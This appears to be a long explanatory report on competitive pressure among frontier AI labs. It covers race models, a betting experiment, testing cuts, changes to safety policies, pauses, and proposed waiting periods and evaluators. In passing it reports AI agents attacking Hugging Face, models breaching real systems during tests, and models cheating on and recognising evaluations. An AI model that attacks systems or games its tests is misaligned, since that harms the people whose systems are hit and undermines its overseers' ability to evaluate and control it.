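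The baseline also divides a fixed amount of danger among the labs. If three labs become four and all keep the same research share, each causes less of the hazard and the total stays the same. Gan's alternative fixes the hazard per lab at one third of the original total, so every newcomer adds danger of its own. A lab then settles where

V = 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π.

Since π falls as labs are added, this gives 7.5% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five, so the pressure on each lab is greatest with three. But the total chance of catastrophe rises with each added lab, from one to five, because the danger from an extra lab outweighs any caution among the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that more firms mean more danger, although their firms divide a fixed pool of resources, while each of Gan's labs brings its own. This agreement makes the direction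 of the effect more believable, but both models assume a large reward for being early.

All of Gan's labs start level, so "another lab" means one level with Anthropic or Google, not a company several months behind. The formula for the prize suggests how much distant followers would matter. When three labs are level, each gains 2.5% of its stake from an extra month of lead, and a lab already a year ahead of both rivals still gains 2.1%. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a lead that long would allow many more precautions. Gan's prize is harder to secure because customers can switch to a later AI model, so the leader is never quite safe. How quickly the pressure fades as the lead grows depends on κ, which nobody has measured.

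### If every lab published its findings at once

Gan's most surprising result concerns the case where every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings. The labs then share one frontier, so any lab's research advances them all.

This removes both reasons to race. No lab can get ahead, so research no longer improves its chance of winning the prize. Each lab's findings also speed up everyone's progress, so its research adds to the danger at every lab. The extra hazard and the time saved grow in the same proportion, so each lab weighs one against the other as the whole industry would and settles where V = r. In the three-lab case, average research falls to 0.06% of computing power, the same as under a common rule.

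AI Futures Project makes a related argument for its proposal to require labs to spend a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 25%, on safety research and to publish the results and most of the code. Regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, but a lab that used this computing power to improve capabilities would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. AI Futures Project concedes that labs might keep their best code and methods out of the safety work to avoid revealing them, which would make the work less useful.

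Open-weight releases do much less than Gan's result requires, because a lab that publishes months after making a discovery has a head start for those months. At Gan's value of κ, a three-month head start multiplies the lab's odds against a rival by about 1.25. Moonshot released Kimi K3 before publishing the weights, and by then it could already use whatever it had learned from training the model.

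Labs also keep some research private, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do with most of their best work. A follower that publishes everything cannot remove the leader's advantage, because the leader can use the follower's findings without sharing its own.

Another problem is that Gan's model includes only domestic labs. Findings that American labs publish also reach Chinese labs, which can publish nothing themselves, gain from the Americans' work, and still race ahead. A requirement to share findings only within the United States would need some way to keep them from reaching foreign labs.

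Finally, a model's weights don't reveal the research findings behind it, such as how the developer chose the training data, which experiments failed or how to build a stronger successor. A technical report can supply some of this, as DeepSeek's did for R1.

Partial openness may even make the race worse, as Bostrom feared. In Gan's model, labs slow down because they share so completely that none can win by being faster. A level of openness between today's secrecy and that extreme could bring rivals closer together without removing the prize for getting ahead.

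### If one lab slows down alone

Gan also asks what happens when one of the three labs limits its own research and the other two respond.

| Restrained lab's research share | Its rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three adopted the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

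Even a lab that almost stops achieves only about 27% of the reduction in the chance of catastrophe that a common rule would. Most of that reduction comes from the lab's own slowdown. If its rivals did not react, the chance would fall to about 61%, and their response lowers it by another four points.

The rivals slow down because they now have less to win from each other. The restrained lab is nearly out of the running, so each rival has about an even chance of the prize instead of one in three. An extra month's lead then raises its expected payoff by 2.25%, down from 2.5%. With a smaller prize or a fourth lab, however, a slight slowdown by one lab would give the others a reason to speed up.

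A shared promise to slow down would not hold in this model either. At the common rule's pace, another month of delay saves only 0.25%, far below the 8.3% a racing lab requires, so each lab would gain by breaking the promise. Rules about safety work have a related weakness if they don't limit speed, as the White House accord of September 2026 does not. If every lab had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, Gan's labs would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, mostly by taking computing power away from serving customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited speed.

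Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, whose model gives more reason for hope about one firm's restraint, see a case for a government-sponsored project that puts safety ahead of speed. Such a project would encourage private competitors to be more careful, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

Gan's result arises partly because each lab chooses one research share for the whole takeoff period. A lab cannot offer to slow down for three months and continue only if its rivals follow. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can, which is why their leader sometimes gains by waiting for a follower. But their model has only two firms, safety improves at a fixed rate, and the only reason to slow down is to keep capability within what is safe. With several labs, each would have to watch all the others, and one that refused to slow down could be enough to restart the race.

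### Misuse, the winner's power and the people who use AI

In both models, the danger comes from developing AI too fast. Neither includes people who use a finished AI system to attack others. A common rule would give defenders more time before a dangerous capability existed. Publishing capability findings immediately would help attackers who had the chips build such a capability as soon as anyone else could.

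*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models misuse separately. A lab decides when to give its new AI to a defender and to an attacker, who then compete. The defender's welfare depends on how far its AI is ahead of the attacker's, so giving both a better AI does not help it. Releasing the AI to defenders first is therefore better than releasing it to everyone at once, which supports programmes such as Project Glasswing. The paper's numbers have weaker support because a panel of language models supplied its estimates of AI capability.

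These models also leave out the ways a monopolist might abuse its power, such as charging high prices, refusing to serve some customers or helping someone seize a government. This makes monopoly look better than it should. If N = 1 in Gan's racing condition, the second term disappears and V = r, so a single lab would choose exactly the pace that a common rule would impose on several. In *Racing to Ruin*, too, a monopolist stops earliest. The models can support the claim that rivals add to the danger of an accident, but they cannot show that the world would be better off without rivals.

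Both models count only the firms' payoffs. A catastrophe costs a firm only its future profits, so even the pace that is best for all the firms together may be too fast for everyone else. On the other hand, the models also leave out customers' gains from better AI. Gan's common rule would leave about 95% of the labs' computing power for customers, up from 45% in the race. Customers would get much more use of existing AI models, but they would wait more than four years longer for the most capable ones and for any medical treatments those might help find.

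## What people and companies do under competitive pressure

The race models predict what a competitor would do if it calculated its best choice and acted on it. Evidence about real competitors comes mainly from an experiment in which people raced each other for small sums of money, and from the public record since 2025 of labs' testing times, safety policy changes and model delays.

### A race for two pounds

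Older experiments on contests found that people often take bigger risks when doing so could improve their rank. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied a race in which speed itself was dangerous. They paired people online, and each player ran a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds.

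The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

Only the winner, or both players after a tie, risked a setback. A winner who suffered one lost everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds therefore had a 30% chance of losing everything.

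The table shows the points a player could expect from a nine-round race.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Always Safe against always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

In the two riskier groups, a pair that stayed Safe did far better than a pair that was always Unsafe. But a player could beat a Safe opponent by choosing Unsafe just once. Even at a maximum risk of 90%, one Unsafe choice in nine rounds carried only a 10% chance of a setback and raised the player's expected score from 59 points to 99. If the opponent also chose Unsafe once, they would tie again and expect 54 points each. Either could then gain by choosing Unsafe a second time, and if they kept matching each other, they would end up near 7 points each.

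### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished the experiment. Their main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 choices. Before collecting data, they registered two main predictions: players would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and a player's taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would help predict Unsafe choices. But players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, and their choice of gamble did not help predict Unsafe choices.

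The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The lower risk may not explain the difference. South Africans made up 69% of that group and 23% of the 60% group. The difference in Unsafe choices was also not statistically significant in an analysis that accounted for nationality, other personal traits and the influence of paired players on each other.

The failed predictions prompted exploratory analyses, which produced the more interesting findings. Players tended to copy their opponents. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often later.

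The copying result is the firmest of these, but when only one player copies, it can look as if both do. If one player prefers Unsafe and the other imitates, the first player's Unsafe choices will often follow the imitator's without being a response to them. The effect was smaller in the analysis the researchers planned in advance, which gave each pair its own baseline. For players who had last chosen Safe, an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by 1.3, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. That analysis may understate copying, because a pair's baseline can include habits its members developed by copying each other.

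The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players chose Safe, a player one step behind had about 1.3 times the odds of choosing Unsafe as a player who was level, a result that barely reached statistical significance. After both chose Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and the player in front was slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

### From players to companies

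Every pair in the experiment raced under the same rules, so the results cannot show whether people would have made safer choices without a rival. The experiment also gave the whole prize to anyone half a step ahead, as *Racing to the Precipice* does, while real labs share the market. With those payoffs, people could have chosen Unsafe often because they calculated that it would earn them more, just as easily as out of fear.

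Companies differ from the players in ways that could make them either more or less careful. An Unsafe player risked only their own winnings, but an AI accident can hurt people outside the lab, so a lab may take risks that it would refuse if it bore all the harm. But a company also has far more to lose than a player's £2, and it has a reputation to protect and lawyers and safety staff who can object.

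The players could also see every choice the others made. A lab can see when a rival releases a model or rewrites its safety policy, but usually not how long the rival spent on testing. If labs copy each other as the players seemed to, the copying should be clearest in public policies and release dates.

Experts are divided about which pressures matter more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the views of 272 experts, who could read one another's comments and revise their ratings. One anonymous expert in the study expects competition to push firms into releasing models even when they privately think outsized harm is probable. Developers also have a reason to hold dangerous models back, because an AI version of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979, would bring a public backlash and new regulation.

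### Less time for testing

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The report relied on eight people familiar with the tests (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that OpenAI allowed six months for testing GPT-4 in 2023 and less than a week for some later tests.

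Swan's *Safety Versus Profits* quotes a tester of o3, a model OpenAI released that month, who blamed commercial pressure, saying that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". The independent evaluator METR had three weeks with an early version of o3 and warned that more thorough tests would probably reveal more. In response to a related complaint that testers often did not get the final model, OpenAI said the versions were "basically identical".

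Comparing six months with a week exaggerates the fall in testing time, because METR had three weeks with the same model that others had for days. Still, several people inside and outside OpenAI described a real reduction. At least three things besides competition could explain it.

Automation is the simplest way that testing could become shorter without becoming worse, since a computer might run in a day what used to take people a month. Four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described a growing set of automated tests that could keep up with frequent releases, alongside slower checks by experts.

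Labs also release models more often. OpenAI explained that it could now improve models without always starting a major new training run. A small update to a model that testers already know takes less work to test than a new model. A lab that releases a model every month cannot give each one six months of testing unless it tests several at once.

Finally, slow tests can become obsolete. Anthropic (2026) supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models could help people do dangerous biological work, but more powerful models are available before such trials finish. In October 2024, Anthropic had already lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led staff to test often rather than thoroughly.

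These explanations account for only part of the record. If automated tests had replaced the slow ones without loss, METR would have had little reason to expect more from a longer evaluation. Labs also choose how often to release models, and if a lab releases them monthly because its rivals do, competition is shortening its testing through the release schedule. Competition therefore probably contributed to OpenAI's cuts, although the direct evidence for this is testimony from people who tested the models rather than an OpenAI document.

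Other labs were also falling short at the time. Swan notes that Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and that Elon Musk's company xAI had published none for Grok 3. A race could explain these lapses, but so could the lack of any American law requiring the reports. The law has since changed, and OpenAI now publishes a separate document explaining how its safety practices meet California's and the European Union's requirements. A later improvement in reporting would therefore not prove that competition had eased.

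In July 2026, some outside testers again complained of having days instead of weeks to test models, this time without naming a lab. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* attributes this partly to American companies racing to release models, but also describes several other problems. Harder tests use so much computing power that they are becoming unaffordable. Testers often share one connection to a model and soon reach its usage limit, so they could not finish a large test even on the old schedule. Models also cheat more and have learned to recognise tests.

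Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed the short deadlines and limited access to testing being voluntary. A lab lets testers in as a favour, so they have to stay on good terms with it. Without an obligation, even a lab with no rivals could treat testers this way, but competition gives it a stronger reason to.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI also wrote in its 2025 framework update that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

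Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. The clause did not lower any safeguard by itself, and its conditions would make it awkward for OpenAI to use quietly. But one careless company could now give OpenAI a reason to be less careful too, which is how a race to the bottom would begin.

Anthropic had a similar clause before OpenAI did. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Version 2 broadened this in October 2024 to any case where another developer was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added its clause six months later. Whether or not OpenAI copied Anthropic, both companies had by then reserved the right to lower their standards if a rival's were lower.

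On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the company's promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That promise had implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time. Anthropic still commits to some measures whatever its rivals do, such as its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Others, including security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model's weights, are now only recommendations for the whole industry.

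An appendix sets out when Anthropic will let its rivals' position affect its pace. It covers "highly capable" models, which could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
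| There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed the rivals' safeguards, and delay until it can |
| A rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first commitment closely resembles the leader's choice in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. None of the three commitments covers a close rival with weak safeguards, the case that worries people who argue that close rivals speed up a dangerous race. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) still had an appendix on competitors.

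Competition is easier to establish as a motive here than for OpenAI's testing times, because Anthropic gave it as a reason. The company argued that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it changed its policy because of a race it expected.

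It gave other reasons too. The danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, because its models passed the easy biology tests but nobody could show that the real danger was high. American politics had turned against regulation. Some of the planned safeguards were also too hard for one company, a problem it would have had even without rivals. The research organisation RAND said that a standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

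The political reason is harder to separate from competition. A law requiring the same safeguards of every company would have removed Anthropic's fear of falling behind. Without such a law, each company's safeguards depend on what it expects its rivals to do.

Anthropic's explanation is also convenient, since dropping the promise leaves it free to keep selling new models. Williams and Freund, who study AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, still largely accept it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they point out that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. They also note that the company did not lower any existing protection. The change weakened a promise about future models, so its effect will be visible only if Anthropic releases a model that the old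 policy would have stopped.

An earlier change loosened Anthropic's policy, though nothing in the policy connects it to a competitor. In May 2025, the month it first switched on the safeguards it called ASL-3, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It explained that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger lay elsewhere. The timing suggests that the need to meet the standard for a new model may also have mattered.

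### OpenAI's code red

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's models on many tests. On 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

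OpenAI denied that it had rushed the model out. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Kahn (2025) reports in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that customers had been testing GPT-5.2 for several weeks, so OpenAI must have had a working version before the code red. However, an anonymous source in Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* says that OpenAI had planned the release for later in December and moved it forward because of its competitors.

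Both accounts could be true, because a company can spend months on a model and still release it a week or two earlier than planned. Neither shows that OpenAI skipped a safety test. Simo said GPT-5.2 was safer than earlier models on almost every measure, including its responses to users in a mental health crisis.

The code red is good evidence that a rival's release can change a lab's priorities within weeks. Its effect on safety is less clear, because the projects Altman delayed included advertising and autonomous agents, and agents can do more damage than a chatbot when something goes wrong. The threat was also smaller than he feared. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI expected to end the code red in January. A lab may therefore hurry to avoid a loss that never comes, much as Anthropic changed its policy because of a situation that had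 not arisen.

### Pauses and withheld models

Labs have also slowed down while rivals were close. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards) on models meant for release. It was also keeping its largest planned run of this kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was holding off on much of its research on hacking and on Astra, its next major model, until security was stronger.

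OpenAI had concluded that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. Its 2025 framework requires safeguards for models at that level during development, not just before release. The pause was therefore roughly what OpenAI had promised, and competition did not stop it from keeping that promise.

The attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face a few weeks earlier probably helped bring about the pause, although OpenAI said its new measures were not simply a reaction to it. A lab that has just had an accident knows that another would be damaging, and public scrutiny makes a pause easier to defend to investors. OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, also had safety problems of its own, having found that its models had breached real systems during tests. The pause does not show that OpenAI would have stopped for a danger that only its own staff could see. OpenAI also seems to have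 lost little ground by pausing, since GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on the Artificial Analysis index in mid-November.

Other developers have held models back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April and Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3. Such decisions can serve commercial interest as well as caution, because withholding a model also protects it from distillation.

### Copying better safeguards

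Labs might copy one another's precautions as well as their safety cuts. Anthropic hoped for this kind of copying, which it called a "race to the top", when it published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic, and some have also built filters like Anthropic's to block requests for help with biological weapons.

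However, a framework is easy to copy, and companies had other reasons to write one. Governments were considering regulation, and a company that already had a policy could hope to influence the rules. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks. The filters are better evidence of a race to the top, because they use computing power and sometimes block legitimate customers. But developers had also begun to worry that their models could help someone make a weapon, so they might have added filters without Anthropic's example.

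Copying can also lower safety standards. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund fear that some will use its 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own, without adding the regular risk reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time. They welcome Anthropic's promise to try to match a rival's better safeguard, which means a competitor could improve Anthropic's safety by developing one that is effective and affordable.

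Rivals have occasionally tested each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a joint exercise in 2025. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) cites the exercise as proof that competing labs can cooperate. A competitor has the expertise to find faults and a commercial reason to look hard. But the exercise covered only models that were already public, so the tests could not delay their release. Felstead suggests that the labs may have avoided unreleased models for fear that an agreement between competitors would draw antitrust scrutiny. The labs also have a commercial reason not to show a rival their next product.

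### Customers who punish and reward caution

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department stopped using Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement allowed a wide range of military uses, including surveillance of Americans.

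Exit, the customer's option to leave, is supposed to restrain labs, but here it works against a lab's attempt to restrain its customer. Close rivals make it easier for any buyer to escape a supplier's terms, whether the supplier set them out of greed or caution. Hugging Face used the same option in July, when it turned from an American model to GLM-5.2.

Competition mattered here because the department could turn to another lab, though a government hostile to Anthropic might have punished it even without a replacement. The episode does not show that OpenAI lowered its standards to win the contract, since OpenAI may have wanted the work on those terms anyway.

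Ordinary users seemed to reward the refusal: in the following days, Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download chart. This helped the company commercially, but it is weak evidence that customers reward safety in general. The dispute was front-page news about weapons and surveillance, and downloading an app takes almost no effort. Few people will learn whether a lab spent three days or three weeks testing a model, so few could choose a product on that basis.

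## Whether a leader can slow down with rivals close behind

A lab can use its lead to work on safety. A lab that is six months ahead can spend up to six months testing and repairing a model before its nearest rival catches up, if the rival keeps the same pace. A lab that is one month ahead and spends six weeks on this work ends up about two weeks behind.

Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, and Amodei wrote in October that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The effect of a delay depends on what the lab delays. A lab that withholds a finished model from customers loses sales, but its own researchers can keep using the model. If the lab postpones training instead, its researchers don't have the model either, and their work may also slow down.

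These leads are short compared with the time that safety work may need. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. But in November he estimated that American frontier companies are usually no more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. No lab's lead over its nearest rival is long enough to allow even one extra year.

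If a limit bound every American lab, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could slow down together without any of them falling behind the others. They would have to worry only about developers outside the limit, most of them Chinese, so they could use up most of a 6-to-12-month lead over those developers instead of the few weeks each lab would have alone.

Amodei also wants Anthropic to stay in front because, he argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a leading lab can pull the others towards safer practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) argued that a lab that expects things to go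 well 80% of the time if it wins, but only 60% if a rival does, should not stop alone, but every lab can believe this about itself.

### From a petition to a six-week delay

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In late July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face, 1,224 employees of frontier companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down.

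The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that this let people sign even if they thought a slowdown was premature. He quotes a 28 July count that put the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Musk's xAI was notably absent. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which did not commit them to anything.

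Amodei went further on 12 September. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as the ones that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's.
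2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first part of the plan, admitting evaluators. Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. OpenAI's promise fits Amodei's hope that labs will copy one another's precautions, but a lab gives up much less by letting in evaluators than by slowing down.

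President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's state-run Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

On 29 September, Trump and the heads or representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check those controls, hire an independent auditor and have a board committee make sure problems were fixed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust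 Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if security and alignment had not improved enough by January. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. After training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable.

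Altman and Brockman answered Amodei's announcement within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI could surpass humans, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Critics contrasted Anthropic's delay with Google's pace. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. All four came out before the announcement, so they can't show how Google responded to it.

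### Why six weeks may amount to three days

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that Anthropic is delaying one training run while its research continues. When the run starts, it can use what the researchers have learned in the meantime.

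A much simpler calculation than the AI Futures Project's gives a similar answer. Anthropic's researchers must work without the new model for six weeks. If that model would have made them 6% faster than the old one does, they lose 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days of progress, though the next Claude may still reach customers six weeks late.

Amodei says the continuing research will offset some but by no means all of the delay, and Lifland thinks the project's model slightly underestimates the effect. If the estimate is roughly right, the delay sets Anthropic back only a few days in the race to automate AI research. The delay is therefore weak evidence that a lab can slow down substantially with rivals close behind.

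The delay could still make Anthropic safer, because the company is using the time for safety and security work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems and has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. If these measures keep someone from stealing the weights, they also protect Anthropic's lead, a benefit not included in an estimate of days lost.

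Outsiders cannot check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic decides when its safeguards are good enough. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to the next stage of work. Anthropic had told investors in an October filing that it had delayed a pretraining run by more than a month to protect its weights, which is some evidence against this because a false statement there would carry legal risk.

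### Tests and evaluators

Amodei now wants Congress to impose rules on every frontier lab. Under his November proposal, a company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would also examine the model, even if the company kept it private, and the government could block its training, internal use or release.

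The leader would lose little of its lead to a follower that had to pass the same tests. It might lose some, because the first lab to reach a new level of capability has to work out with the testers what counts as safe. If that took the leader three months and a follower could reuse the answer and pass in one month, the lead would shrink by two months.

Open developers would find the tests harder to pass because they have to show that a model's weights are safe even after someone has removed the safeguards, while a closed lab can submit its model together with the filters that block dangerous requests. Beyond some level of capability, applying the same test to both could mean that companies may sell access to a model but not publish its weights.

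Testing also gives officials discretion. AI Futures Project warns that a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, whereas a limit on computing power would apply equally to all companies. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports letting the government block models but thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is too immature.

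Evaluators inside the labs could check how a lab trains its models and whether it keeps its promises, which a test of a finished model would miss. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes station in banks. The leader could then slow down with less fear that a rival was secretly racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that fear undermines restraint. Close followers would get the same assurance about the leader. Both would have to trust the evaluators with their secrets, especially if the same organisation worked inside several labs.

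An open developer's training process is as hidden as a closed lab's, so evaluators would be useful at both. But evaluators could not see how other people trained or used the weights after the developer published them.

### Limits on speed

Labs can pass every test and still move too fast, so Amodei also proposes requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait. The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

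Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate what such waits would do if labs applied them to every new AI model. Gould and Bostock (2026) used it to do the same in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, here means AI far beyond human ability.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI research is fully automated | Delay before nearly all white-collar work is automated | Delay before superintelligence |
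|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | Not estimated | Not estimated | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | Not estimated |

The total delay can exceed a single waiting period because each new model has to wait. It is still far short of a year or two because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compared Anthropic's 14-day wait to a driver slowing from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

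If every lab has to wait equally long before using a new model for research, the leader stays just as far ahead. Suppose the leader finishes a model on 1 January and its closest rival finishes an equal one on 1 March. With a 90-day wait, the leader can use its model from 1 April and the rival from 30 May, so the leader is still two months ahead. A Chinese lab that is seven months behind and does not wait can use its model from 1 August, which cuts the leader's advantage over it from seven months to four.

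The AI Futures Project has suggested a wait of about nine months. The leader would then have to wait until 1 October, two months after the Chinese lab. Customers would also usually get a model before its developer could use it for research, so a foreign lab might rent an American model and use it to speed up its own work while the developer was still waiting.

If the rule covered only the most capable models, it would not affect open developers well behind the frontier. But if an open developer published a frontier model, nobody could make everyone who downloaded it wait.

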